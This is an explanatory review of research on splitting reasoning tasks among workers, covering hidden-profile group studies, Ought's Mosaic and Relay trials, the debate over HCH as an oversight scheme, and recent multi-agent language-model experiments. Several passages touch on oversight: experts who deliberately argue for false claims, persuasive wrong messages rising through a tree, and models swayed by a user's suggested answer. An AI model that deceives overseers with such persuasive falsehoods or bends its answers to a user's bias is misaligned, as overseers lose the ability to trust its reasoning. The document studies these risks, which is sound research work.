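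| | Everyone has all the facts | Facts split, B looks best | Facts split, B or C looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Students who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

Discussion made the split groups' judgement slightly worse, with support for A falling from 23% to 19% across both kinds of group. Support among the students with all the facts had started at 67%, so the share of the gap recovered is about −0.1. Seven split groups chose A, but each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

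Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all four know comes up with probability

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

The students also had to hand in their information sheets before the discussion, so a fact that its only owner forgot was gone.

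Preferences make this worse because people tend to remember and bring up points in favour of the candidate they already like. In the split groups, about three-quarters of the students started out preferring B or C. Before and after the discussion, Stasser and Titus asked the students to list what they remembered. In the split groups, discussion improved their recall of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. It didn't significantly improve their recall of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

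In the groups of three studied in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), the quality of the decision depended only on how much of the unshared information the members discussed. This partly supports the idea that groups simply need to get the facts out, but doing so is not enough.

In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) removed the group discussion. They had people choose the best of three job candidates on their own and varied only how they received the information.

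| How the information arrived | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One complete list | 87% of 15 people |
| Three partial lists, all at once | 78% of 18 people |
| One partial list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% of 16 people |
| One partial list per member, then a group discussion | 7% of 15 groups |

The people in the second and third rows ended up with the same three sheets, but those in the third row, who formed an opinion from one sheet first, did 53 percentage points worse. Once people have a favourite, they tend to judge the evidence against it as weaker than the evidence for it, so the facts they see later have little effect. The samples are small, and the people in the third row may have trusted their first list more because it was labelled as their own, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to either.

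*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers another explanation, which is that people don't allow for having heard the same fact several times. This seems to have done little harm in the job-candidate experiment, since people who received all three lists at once also saw the shared facts three times and did nearly as well as those with one complete list.

Faulmüller and colleagues also calculated how often groups would choose correctly if members shared every fact but 75% of them still preferred a wrong option. Under majority rule, a group of three would succeed 16% of the time. If one member who sees the right answer can always persuade the others, the figure is $1 - 0.75^3$, or about 58%. The real groups chose correctly 7% of the time, which is much closer to the result for majority rule.

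Later studies have found the same pattern. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with split information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything. It matters whether "eight times" refers to probabilities or odds, because the two ratios can differ widely. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the ratio is 4.5 for probabilities and 22 for odds.

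Larger groups in these studies talked longer but did not make better decisions. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports from the same analysis that meeting by computer made no difference either. Changing the rules of the discussion can help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, although the benefit may be smaller when the best option is more thoroughly hidden.

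Factored cognition also differs from these group discussions, in some ways for the better. Suppose a worker who has read nothing asks all four members of one of Stasser and Titus's split groups to list everything they were told about each candidate. The worker will get every fact, including all eight of A's good points, and will be in much the same position as the people who received three lists at once and were right 78% of the time. The danger arises when a worker reads one piece and forms a view before asking questions. Workers in Ought's reading trials could easily have done this, since they often saw part of the passage before deciding what to ask.

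### Where a slice was enough

How much a worker sees matters less than whether it is typical of the whole. Stasser and Titus illustrate this with an imaginary group of three people choosing between two options, with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B. If each person knows three facts for A and two for B, everyone prefers A and a simple vote picks the better option. If each person instead knows three facts for A and all four for B, everyone prefers B, the worse option, despite knowing seven facts rather than five.

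Slices of a story or a film review are rarely typical in this sense, and in Ought's 2020 experiment the experts who argued for false claims deliberately picked atypical quotes. For an article about New York, it hardly matters whether a fact about the subway is typical of the city, because the paragraph on transport needs it.

It also matters whether anything compares the pieces afterwards. Cascade's workers knew no more about the whole than the sentence judges did, but a program compared all their answers and removed most of the duplicate categories, while the judges' verdicts were only tallied. The program could find duplicates by counting the tips that categories shared. It couldn't detect that commitment isn't a type of prioritizing, because that depends on what the words mean.

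The sentence judges might have caught the inconsistency in the app's name if the work had been divided differently. Someone shown only the phrases that named the app, collected from the whole article, would have spotted it in seconds without reading a complete sentence. But to collect those phrases, someone would first have had to realise that the name was worth checking, and no single sentence gives any reason to think so.

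## Which features of the workspace helped or hurt

A Mosaic worker who made no progress on a reading question may have lacked context, run out of time, received a badly worded subquestion, or opened a workspace where nobody had explained what was left to do. Better software or habits might remove all of these causes except the missing context, but a count of solved questions doesn't show which cause was responsible.

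The July 2018 version of Mosaic, Ought's software, let people build trees of questions and answers but couldn't distribute work among several users. Ought already suspected that it had built a graphical app too early. By December a web developer, Zak Miller, had overhauled Mosaic, mostly following participants' suggestions. In 2019 Ought began a more flexible successor, Mosaic2, because the original suited factored generation better than factored evaluation.

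### Ninety seconds or 400 characters

Without some limit, a participant could read the whole passage and answer the question. Mosaic's limit of about 90 seconds per workspace forced people to split the work, but Ought thought the "frantic action" it caused might make the problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters into and out of each workspace.

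This would give workers more time but much less to read. At 1,250 characters a minute, someone who does nothing else can read almost 1,900 characters in 90 seconds, and 400 in about 19 seconds. A worker who sees only that the letter-writer calls her brother's business "bold" would not know about the joke in the opening lines, however long they thought about the word.

Ought moved to character limits in its later experiments, and a review of individual mistakes found that some quotations were slightly too short to convey their meaning. The evidence against the time limit is an impression that the work was rushed. Ought dropped the time limit in its last Mosaic session but reported no separate result for that session.

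Time limits improved crowd workers' answers in a controlled test on a simpler task. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, had workers judge whether documents were relevant to a topic, and compared their answers with editorial judgments. The answers were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds for each document. But those workers had one decision to make about the document in front of them. A Mosaic worker had to understand a question, decide whether to split it and word the subquestions, so a deadline that keeps a casual worker focused could easily hurt someone who needs time to plan.

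### Who works on what, and for how long

Ought originally planned for a human manager to hand out the tasks, but people found this harder than expected. With seven to ten participants spending 90 seconds on each visit, somebody needs a new workspace every 9 to 13 seconds, and the manager has to know which subquestions already have answers. Once software did the scheduling, Ought could run sessions with several users. Ought observed this benefit rather than measuring it, but the evidence is fairly convincing because the sessions hardly seem possible without some automatic scheduler.

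Ought's scheduler spread work evenly over the exam questions, which may have reduced the number solved. Suppose seven people have an hour for five questions that each need 1.5 hours of labour. If they spread their time evenly, each question gets 1.4 hours and none is finished, whereas they could finish four by taking the questions one after another. But seven people can't always work on one question at once, because some have to wait for answers to subquestions. Spreading them over several questions keeps them busy. Ought didn't compare the two rules.

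A worker who passed part of a time budget to a subquestion had to decide how much to give it before anyone knew how hard it was. With 12 minutes, or eight visits, a worker might use one visit to split the question, give three to each of two subquestions and keep one for combining the answers. If one subquestion needs a single visit and the other needs five, the total is enough, but someone has to return the two spare visits from the easier subquestion so that the harder one can use them.

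Ought's early design document *Networks of Workspaces* listed budgets as an open question. Participants had not settled it by the end of 2018, and no trial compared Mosaic with and without budgets.

### Letting someone skip most of the tree

Ought added oracles to Mosaic to save labour. These were fully informed helpers with unlimited budgets, who answered the subquestions that seemed likely to reveal the least about whether decomposition works.

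An oracle can put back the context that the experiment is supposed to remove. If asked what the second paragraph of the letter reveals, an oracle who knows about the joke would probably reply that the sister is mocking the business when she calls it "bold". A worker who saw only that paragraph could not have said this, so a tree that succeeds with the oracle's answer might have failed without it. Oracles could avoid the problem by answering only from the text that the subquestion refers to, though this takes some discipline from a person who has read everything. Ought published no comparison of trees with and without oracles.

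Most Interesting Branch, the version of the 2019 game in which the honest and malicious experts argue over a single path, saves even more work. If every judge asks six questions, three layers contain 258 subquestions, but a single path contains only three. The experts choose the path, and each has a reason to pick the point where the other is weakest, so their choices are probably a better guide to which branches matter than an experimenter's guess. However, Ought published no completion rates for either version of the game, so the evidence for this benefit is the arithmetic and Ought's experience with unfinished trees.

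### Several people on the same piece

Even a skilled judge sometimes misreads a question, so in October 2019 Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and take a vote, to keep a malicious expert from winning because of one avoidable mistake. In the 2020 experiment, Ought collected several judgments per step.

This is the only feature for which Ought published results under different settings, though it didn't test several judges per step against one.

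The number of judges also varied from step to step. When the rule relies on the lowest judgment, a true claim is more likely to fail if more judges score it. If each judge has a 5% chance of giving a mistakenly low score, a step with four judges has a 19% chance of receiving at least one, and a step with 12 judges has a 46% chance.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions. Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough to participants and adjusted the instructions slightly during the experiment. Judges had to say how likely a claim was *assuming* that its subclaims were true. A judge who overlooked that condition and marked the claim down because a subclaim seemed doubtful was answering a different question from the other judges, and taking a vote doesn't fix that. Ought suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

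### What to leave for the next player

Relay left most of these choices to its players. At first they got as far as they could on each puzzle and left haphazard notes. Then some began to label their notes with square brackets or cross out old text, so that later players could see what to read and what to skip. Goldhaber wanted to go further and let players hide everything the next player didn't need, the way an outlining program folds details under a heading.

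One player spent a whole turn reading ten pages of notes and had no time even to restate the problem for the next person, so the turn did not improve the document. But a newcomer asked to write a fast primality test can check the result without knowing the rest of the puzzle, since the test should reject 91, which is 7 × 13, and accept 97.

Some requests can't be made self-contained. One player pointed out that finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code, so a worker asked to "find out why the answer is wrong" has a clear next step but may need more than ten minutes to begin.

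Goldhaber advised deciding first what a subtask must return to the person who asked for it. A player told to "look into the primes" might come back with a formula, a web link or three pages of thoughts. If the request is for a function that returns true when a number is prime, the player knows when they have finished, and the next person can use the function without reading how it works. The advice comes from watching many rounds of Relay, not from a test.

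Ought listed three strategies that seemed helpful:

- Spend part of the turn planning the next one, for instance by restating the problem more simply.
- Write tests for subproblems.
- Keep a task list that separates good next steps from tasks that are still too vague.

Shlegeris's original idea for the game already included a stack of tasks, such as investigating one approach and summarising how promising it looked. The best single example supports using tests, because a small test would have exposed the faulty line in the 41-player chain. But Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies worked best.

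On a puzzle called "Prime Triples Geometric Sequence", some players spent their turns tidying a messy document and writing out the next steps. A reader of Goldhaber and Evans's account later suggested having every nth player only tidy. If every fifth player does this, the other four must each save 2.5 minutes to make up for the turn. That seems achievable when people are spending whole turns reading, but not when the document is already in good order.

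All this writing takes time away from the puzzle. Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, observe that explaining a complex job to crowd workers can be more work than it is worth. They compared several ways to explain it and counted the requester's effort against each. Relay players faced a similar choice and had only ten minutes.

### Controlled tests of handover notes

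Other researchers have tested what people and AI agents should pass on. In one experiment, French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving its weights. The students worked in 28 chains of five, and each student after the first received the previous student's last two designs and their scores. In half of the chains, they also received a written theory of how the wheel worked.

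The wheels got faster in both groups, and the theories had no noticeable effect on their speed, but they did affect what the students tried. Speed depended on two factors, and students who inherited a theory about one mostly built wheels that fitted the theory and understood the other factor less well. For Relay, this suggests handing over results and tests more readily than explanations. A confident note that the bug must be in the mathematics could keep several players away from the faulty line of code.

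Short messages can work well. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared forms of handover by interrupting AI coding agents partway through a task. The next agent always received the same files, either alone or with a record of the earlier work. These are the results when one model, Qwen, took over from itself:

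| What the next agent received | Tasks solved | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and the full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and a note with fixed fields | 50.8% | 55 |

Any record of the earlier work saved a lot of effort, but the format of the notes hardly mattered here. Neither format was consistently better when two other models took over. The full log saved the most steps, but it is a poor model for Relay because it brought the median starting prompt to 87,000 characters, which would take a person about 70 minutes to read.

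Liu also found little benefit from a prescribed format, although the format resembled the labels and task lists in Relay. In this experiment, AI agents took turns in small worlds with hidden rules and passed on notes of at most 300 characters. Telling them to list what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open made little difference, but longer notes helped.

Performance improved much more when the writer of each note could read the record of every earlier turn, instead of only the previous note and the latest turn. In the worlds where the chain had lost the most compared with a single agent that kept its whole history, this change recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the stronger models. The notes did not get longer.

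If people are similar, an ordinary Relay player is the wrong person to tidy the document, because they can't read its whole history in ten minutes. An editor without a time limit might do much better, but would know more than any of the players, so the chain would no longer show what people can do when nobody has the full context.

### Rules, habits and familiar teammates

In early internal tests, Ought asked Mosaic users to hold back, for example by not using all their available time and not opening too many pointers. A pointer stands in for a piece of text, and a worker can open it or pass it on unread. Ought later dropped these rules and let people do anything the software allowed. This made taking part easier, but participants still needed to agree on how to use shared time. They began to collect norms in a strategies document but did not yet follow them consistently.

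Stable teams might have settled such questions. Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) call familiarity a fundamental condition for effective teams, and they built *Huddler* to bring together crowd workers who have worked together before, even when their availability is unpredictable. In a decomposition experiment, though, teammates who have discussed a puzzle or worked on another part of it know things that aren't in the workspace. If a stable team improved, its score alone wouldn't show whether its handovers got better or its members were less isolated.

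### Almost no comparisons

The rule for combining judgments is the only feature of Ought's own trials that has published results for several alternatives on the same data. Automatic scheduling at least replaced a method that people had found too difficult. The case for character limits, budgets, oracles, single branches, shared norms and all of the Relay handover practices rests on the impressions of staff and participants. Controlled experiments have tested time limits and handover notes, but on other tasks, and several of them used AI agents.

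This was partly deliberate. Stuhlmüller explained that the early trials were meant to produce feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week, and that scaling up any earlier version would have been a mistake. That is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but it means we can't tell how much of the gap the tools caused.

A simple trial would not have shown whether tidying helped either. If Ought had added tidying turns to half of Relay's 40 puzzles, it could have expected about two solutions in the other half at the observed success rate. Even if tidying had doubled that rate, the difference between four solutions and two could easily be chance. It would have been better to measure how long each player spent reading before first changing the notes or the code. With 281 turns, Ought could then have learned whether a tidy document saves time, even if hardly anyone solved a puzzle.

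## Whether the gap shows a limit of decomposition or of unpractised teams

Ought's trials hardly ever compared one workspace with another, so people could draw different conclusions from the same results. In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the results confirmed that people are bad at splitting up problems that require thinking, which he said anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows. Ben Goldhaber, who ran Relay, thought his trial had settled very little. Practice and better software should close the gap if inexperience caused it, but a gap will remain however skilled the workers become if splitting a problem destroys information that the answer depends on.

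### The argument from real organisations

Wentworth presented his argument as a deliberately uncharitable rant and said his considered view was kinder. He mainly criticised HCH, an imaginary person who can consult endless copies of the same setup, and called it an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders of HCH expect its workers to do better than real bureaucrats because they would all be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too, and their organisations still perform badly. He blamed a shortage of people who can coordinate others and a shortage of good interfaces, meaning places to divide a job so that neither side needs to know much about the other.

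Wentworth gave examples in an earlier essay, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*. The marketing department of a car dealership advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when customers call. During the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an officer who needed to reach the other force had to walk to a pay phone. Wentworth also inferred that coordination is scarce from the high pay of managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers, who coordinate people for a living. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* applies a similar idea to the boundaries between departments.

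Only some of this evidence bears on factored cognition. The officers in Grenada had no working communication channel, whereas every workspace in Ought's trials provided one. The dealership is a closer match, because its salespeople could have asked about the advertisements if they had thought to. High pay for managers supports both sides, since firms would not pay it unless dividing the work was still worth the expense.

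An alignment researcher who had worked in engineering gave a stronger example in the comments. In this researcher's experience, a team of ten can design a better device than any one member could, but only because all ten constantly explain things to one another until their knowledge of the project largely overlaps. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and someone has to understand both to see it. The researcher expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it, even though the total labour would be the same, because nobody would know enough to notice that the team had divided the work in the wrong place.

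Another commenter objected that companies plainly get more done than individuals. Among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when its founders and investors cash out rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth answered that success may cause hiring rather than result from it, and pointed out that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, a company can let one person do a large part of the thinking, which factored cognition doesn't allow.

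He accepted that people split some problems very well, as on assembly lines. But anyone who relies on decomposition to align AI has to split nearly every subproblem, and failing on a single one can ruin the result. If a project has 50 subproblems and people have a 98% chance of splitting each one well, they have only a $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, chance of splitting all 50 well. A human team could give a subproblem it can't split to someone with the full context, but overseers of a very advanced AI system may have no such person.

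### What each side expected from Relay

Wentworth also relied on a Relay participant, who told him that players used up their turns catching up, repeated one another's work and got little from the shared notes. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought Goldhaber and Evans's published account basically matched this.

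Players struggled with long notes, but on "Prize Strings" they built on one another's work. The four solved puzzles took 24 turns in total, and the published account doesn't show whether the last player on each one ignored the earlier players' work. If they did, differences in skill explain the successes as well as many of the wasted turns.

Relay was also a fairly favourable test of decomposition by Wentworth's standards, because he expected decomposition to work better in mathematics than in anything that involves the real world. He says he foresaw the failure when Paul Christiano told him about an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019. Relay had ended the previous November, so either he was predicting the result of a later experiment or he has misremembered the date.

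Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about decomposition, made his forecast before anyone had played. For a puzzle that would take one person about five hours, he expected a slowdown of more than 50 times, or over 250 person-hours (1,500 ten-minute turns). A 45-minute puzzle seemed much more feasible to him, though he thought the fifth player might simply ignore the first four and work out the answer. Shah expected weak results and stayed hopeful, while Wentworth took them as confirmation. Both had expected the results, so neither had much reason to change his mind.

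Shah would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns, and a simple model shows why. If a player spends $r$ minutes of each $T$-minute turn reading in and the rest making progress, then

$$\text{labour ratio} = \frac{T}{T-r}.$$

Depending on the time limit, reading-in time can slow a team modestly or stop it completely. Relay's minimum ratio of 3.7 for its ten timed puzzles would follow if players spent 7.3 of their ten minutes reading. With the same reading time and 30-minute turns, the ratio would be only 1.3. But once the notes take ten minutes to read, a chain of ten-minute turns stops making progress, however many players are added.

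### Shared goals and persuasive mistakes

Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but doubted that evidence from companies carries over to it, because employees have different interests and are expensive. In economists' models, much of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people distorting information or claiming credit to benefit themselves. Dai asked why workers with the same goal and unlimited free labour should still run into the problems of real organisations.

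Wentworth answered that a shared goal doesn't tell people where their effort is needed. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic whose members spent hours every week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. They then began charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The members trusted each other to report honestly, but the charge still saved a great deal of discussion because it is hard to know how much an activity harms or benefits someone else.

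The house is good evidence that coordination takes time and effort even when people mean well. Dai's point about free labour still holds, though, because hours of negotiation matter only to people who have a better use for the time.

Wentworth's other reply, which doesn't depend on cost, is that some worker in a very large tree will occasionally send back a message that is wrong but very convincing. Workers pass on what convinces them, so the most persuasive messages will reach the top, whether or not they are true. If every worker asks two subquestions, the twentieth layer below the top contains $2^{20}$, or about a million, workers. If one in a million writes such a message, that layer will produce about one. If each of the 20 people above has a 90% chance of passing it on, it has a 12% chance of reaching the top. At 99% each, that chance rises to 82%.

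No human trial has come close to this size. The nearest evidence comes from Ought's 2020 judges, who tended to believe what they read even when it was false. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if workers could test their answers by experiment. Relay had a check of this kind on the final answer, but none on the steps.

### Copies of one worker

The workers in HCH could all be copies of one person or model. They would have the same skills and use words the same way, and they might find one another's code easier to trust. Shah imagined that a group of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone, as long as they had time to learn and refine a way of working. Wentworth agreed that a small team of copies of himself would do better than one of him. But he thought they would refuse to run a bureaucracy, and he distrusted his own optimism, because most people probably believe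 that a bureaucracy staffed by themselves would avoid the usual failures.

Identical workers would solve most of the problem of uneven skill, but they would still need good handovers, because one copy doesn't know what another has just read. Shah acknowledged in his forecast that even a copy of him who knew the answer would find it hard to explain the solution to another copy. One Relay player compared taking a turn to coming back to their own project after a break, when poor notes force them to work everything out again. KC and Budathoki's coding model needed far fewer steps when it had a record of the earlier work, even when it took over from itself.

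Shah's argument about training is more persuasive. In a human team everyone has to learn the protocol, so the total training needed rises with the number of people, but developers could train one model and copy it. Shah suspected that Relay players, too, would have done much better with a protocol agreed in advance. Wentworth accepted the argument about training, but thought that anyone who relied on it should make protocols central to their proposal and test them on people now. He credited Ought with doing roughly that.

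### Hired strangers or trained overseers

William Saunders argued that people often picture the wrong kind of worker when they ask whether HCH would be safe. He described three possibilities:

- **Mechanical Turk:** Bob, a hired stranger, sees one question, thinks briefly, asks other strangers some subquestions and combines their answers.
- **Lookup table:** Alice and her team of AI safety researchers write down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each, they list the subquestions and write simple code to combine the answers.
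- **Overseer's manual:** Alice's team writes a manual on splitting questions, based on many experiments, and Bob studies it before he starts.

The lookup table is a thought experiment. At one entry a minute, it would take more than 800 years of full-time work. Bob and his manual replace it, much as a translator replaces an impossibly long list of German translations of every ten-word English sentence.

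Saunders was concerned more with safety than with accuracy. He found it hard to trust well-meaning strangers to keep a very large computation from handing control to an unsafe process, and had more trust in the design work that Alice's team does beforehand. His distinction also matters for the human trials. Neither Relay nor Mosaic had a tested manual of this kind, so neither shows what people can do with good instructions.

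Dai objected that a manual removes part of HCH's appeal. If workers mostly follow rules, researchers have to foresee every important problem in reasoning before they build the system. Saunders partly agreed, but pointed out that a person with a manual can still understand a question that contains a typo. Lost context raises the same difficulty. A rule that workers always ask about the opening of a letter would have revealed the joke about the brother's business, but a manual couldn't list every place where an important detail might be.

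### What practice could remove

Stuhlmüller's verdict of "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" was tentative, and Ought did not intend the 2018 trials as substantial evidence either way. Stuhlmüller thought larger experiments would be needed over time. The Relay groups found the puzzles hard, but Goldhaber couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software.

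Looking back in 2022, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it. When an experiment failed, Ought didn't know whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. Its findings had seemed "brittle", and it doubted they would hold in real use.

These are good reasons not to treat the failures as proof of a limit, but they don't show that practised teams would succeed. Ought noted that its participants needed repeated work on reading questions in particular to get as far as they did. Practice helps much less if a team has to start again with every new kind of problem.

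The best evidence here comes from Verroios and Bernstein's context tree, which used strangers from a marketplace who had no practice as a team. They followed a protocol the researchers had designed, so they didn't have to invent one, and they came close to the accuracy of people who watched the whole film. Inexperience therefore doesn't have to cause a large accuracy gap. The extra labour is harder to remove because the method depends on summaries, though practice could make them faster to write and read.

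### When extra labour buys nothing

A labour ratio of 12 would rule out most uses of human teams, but it may matter little for machines. If an expert charges $100 for an hour's work and a model can do the same work for $1, a team of models with a ratio of 12 costs $12. Amplification also moves much of this expense into training. But a competitor who doesn't split the work pays only $1, so developers would still be tempted not to split it.

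A ratio that grows with the size of the team is a bigger concern. One commenter's rule of thumb, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, is that output rises with the square root of the number of people. By that rule, 100 workers do the work of 10, a ratio of 10, and 10,000 do the work of 100, a ratio of 100. At the prices above, a team of 10,000 model copies would cost as much as the experts it replaced.

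For Verroios and Bernstein's film, paying for more workers who each saw one slice did not improve accuracy, but paying for summaries recovered nearly all of the loss. A barrier under one protocol may therefore disappear under another, so to show a limit of decomposition itself, Wentworth would need to show that no protocol works for some important problems. Defenders of decomposition also have a lot to prove, since a protocol that works for films may not work for other problems.

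In a narrow sense, decomposition can compute anything a computer can. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used question-answering to run the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computer program. After Elkins had worked through two small expressions, the software could evaluate all others without human help.

Wentworth answers arguments like this by saying that people could also act as transistors and together run an AI program that none of them understood. The group might solve the problem, but its members could no longer judge whether the reasoning was sound, which was the purpose of dividing it among people. For oversight, each piece has to be small enough for one worker and contain enough of the problem for that worker to judge it.

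### Separating the sources of the gap

Missing information, time spent getting up to speed, errors inherited from earlier workers, uneven skill and poor tools all make a team look worse than one person who reads everything. These problems need different remedies, and no single study separates all five.

| Source of the gap | Would practice help? | Would identical copies help? | Study that best isolates it |
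|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Only where workers learn what to ask | No | Verroios and Bernstein; Läubli and colleagues |
| Reading-in time | Yes, through clearer notes | A little | KC and Budathoki, with AI agents |
| Errors passed along | Yes, through tests | Not if copies share blind spots | Li and colleagues |
| Uneven skill | Slowly | Yes | None |
| Poor tools | Partly, as users find workarounds | No | Maddalena and colleagues, for time limits only |

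Verroios and Bernstein's comparison of workers who read only a slice with workers who read the whole source is useful because neither group had to take over anyone's work. Läubli and colleagues went further by having the same translators judge the same translations with and without the surrounding text. Li and colleagues could follow mistakes from one step to the next. In Relay, all five sources could vary at once, so its results fit Wentworth's explanation and Goldhaber's equally well.

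A reader of Goldhaber and Evans's account was interested in how dividing work among several people differs from one person dividing it over time. A trial could build on that idea. Suppose people need 40 minutes for a puzzle in one sitting, 60 when they work in ten-minute turns a week apart, 100 when equally skilled players take turns, and 150 when the players' skills vary as widely as Relay's did. Interruptions would then add 20 minutes, taking over from someone else would add 40, and uneven skill would add 50. People would remember a puzzle they had already solved, so the trial would need many similar puzzles and a random assignment of people to conditions. Running it again after a few months of practice would show which of the three delays had shrunk.

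## Whether the same gaps appear when language models do the work

Unlike a person, a language model doesn't remember a puzzle it solved in an earlier trial. Researchers can therefore give one model the same task under every condition, so tiredness and uneven skill can't explain a difference in results. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this. On short sources, models that each see part of the evidence usually still do worse than one model that sees all of it. On very long sources the result often reverses, because the single model handles that much text poorly.

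### From human workers to model calls

After its human experiments ended, Ought developed Elicit into an assistant for reviewing academic papers. Elicit used programs that called a language model many times, each time for one small step. In September 2022 Ought released a tutorial on writing such programs and a tool for inspecting them.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved these programs. A developer ran a program on papers with known answers, found the step that failed, split that step further or reworded it, and tried again. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The baselines were simpler programs, so these gains reflect both the splitting and the developer's repeated corrections. Reppert and colleagues thought that splitting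 helped mostly because the model made better use of long texts.

A 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, came closer to the design of the experiments with human workers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had one model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model reasoned in one of three ways. The last column shows how its accuracy changed when the prompt pushed it towards a particular answer, for instance by including the user's suggestion.

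| How the model reasoned | Correct answers | Change under a biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, in one go | 86.0% | −11.3 points |
| Through subquestions, all in one context | 85.6% | −16.0 points |
| Through subquestions, each in a separate context | 81.8% | −3.6 points |

The middle row is like one person doing the entire breakdown alone. Writing out subquestions lowered the score by 0.4 points. Answering each subquestion without seeing the original question lowered it by another 3.8 points, and this isolated version scored lowest on all four sets of questions. It also planned its subquestions in batches, so lost context may not explain all of the 3.8-point drop.

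Isolation also had a benefit. Someone who is asked only how big a Great Dane is never sees the user's suggested answer and can't be swayed by it. For oversight, that protection might be worth losing a few points of accuracy.

### Groups in which each model holds some of the facts

HiddenBench is the closest copy of a human experiment. It is a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which the members of a group together have all the facts but each has only some. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) ran it on 15 models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

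In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a road and some footpaths lead to North Hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths, which makes North Hill look bad. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. No single one of these facts closes a route, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

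After discussion, groups of models with split facts were right 30.1% of the time. A single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also ran three of the tasks with people in 2025, in 24 groups of four who chatted for 15 minutes. (Other human trials continue too, including a large one with a language model as the group's facilitator, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025).)

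| Three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the complete facts but worse at gathering those facts from a group. Both GPT-4.1 and the people it was compared with did better than Stasser and Titus's students, whose discussions recovered nothing.

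The size of the gap on the full benchmark partly reflects how Li and colleagues built it. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and they kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some. The share of the gap that a group closes through discussion is more informative, and it varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro closed about 59% of its gap, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve.

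To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 tasks:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.037 | 0.173 |
| A secretary sums up every round | 0.241 | 0.713 |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and one doubt about the favourite, then all decide | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 0.926 | 0.982 |

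The models could therefore combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to mention their private facts or ask what the others knew. In weaker groups, agents quickly agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured, and the private facts never came up. GPT-4.1 may have gained so little from a secretary because a secretary can only repeat facts that an agent has already mentioned.

The instructions may have contributed. Li and colleagues told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. That was enough room for the one private fact each agent had in the evacuation task, but asking for brevity does little to encourage agents to list everything they know. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy on the three tasks only to 0.467.

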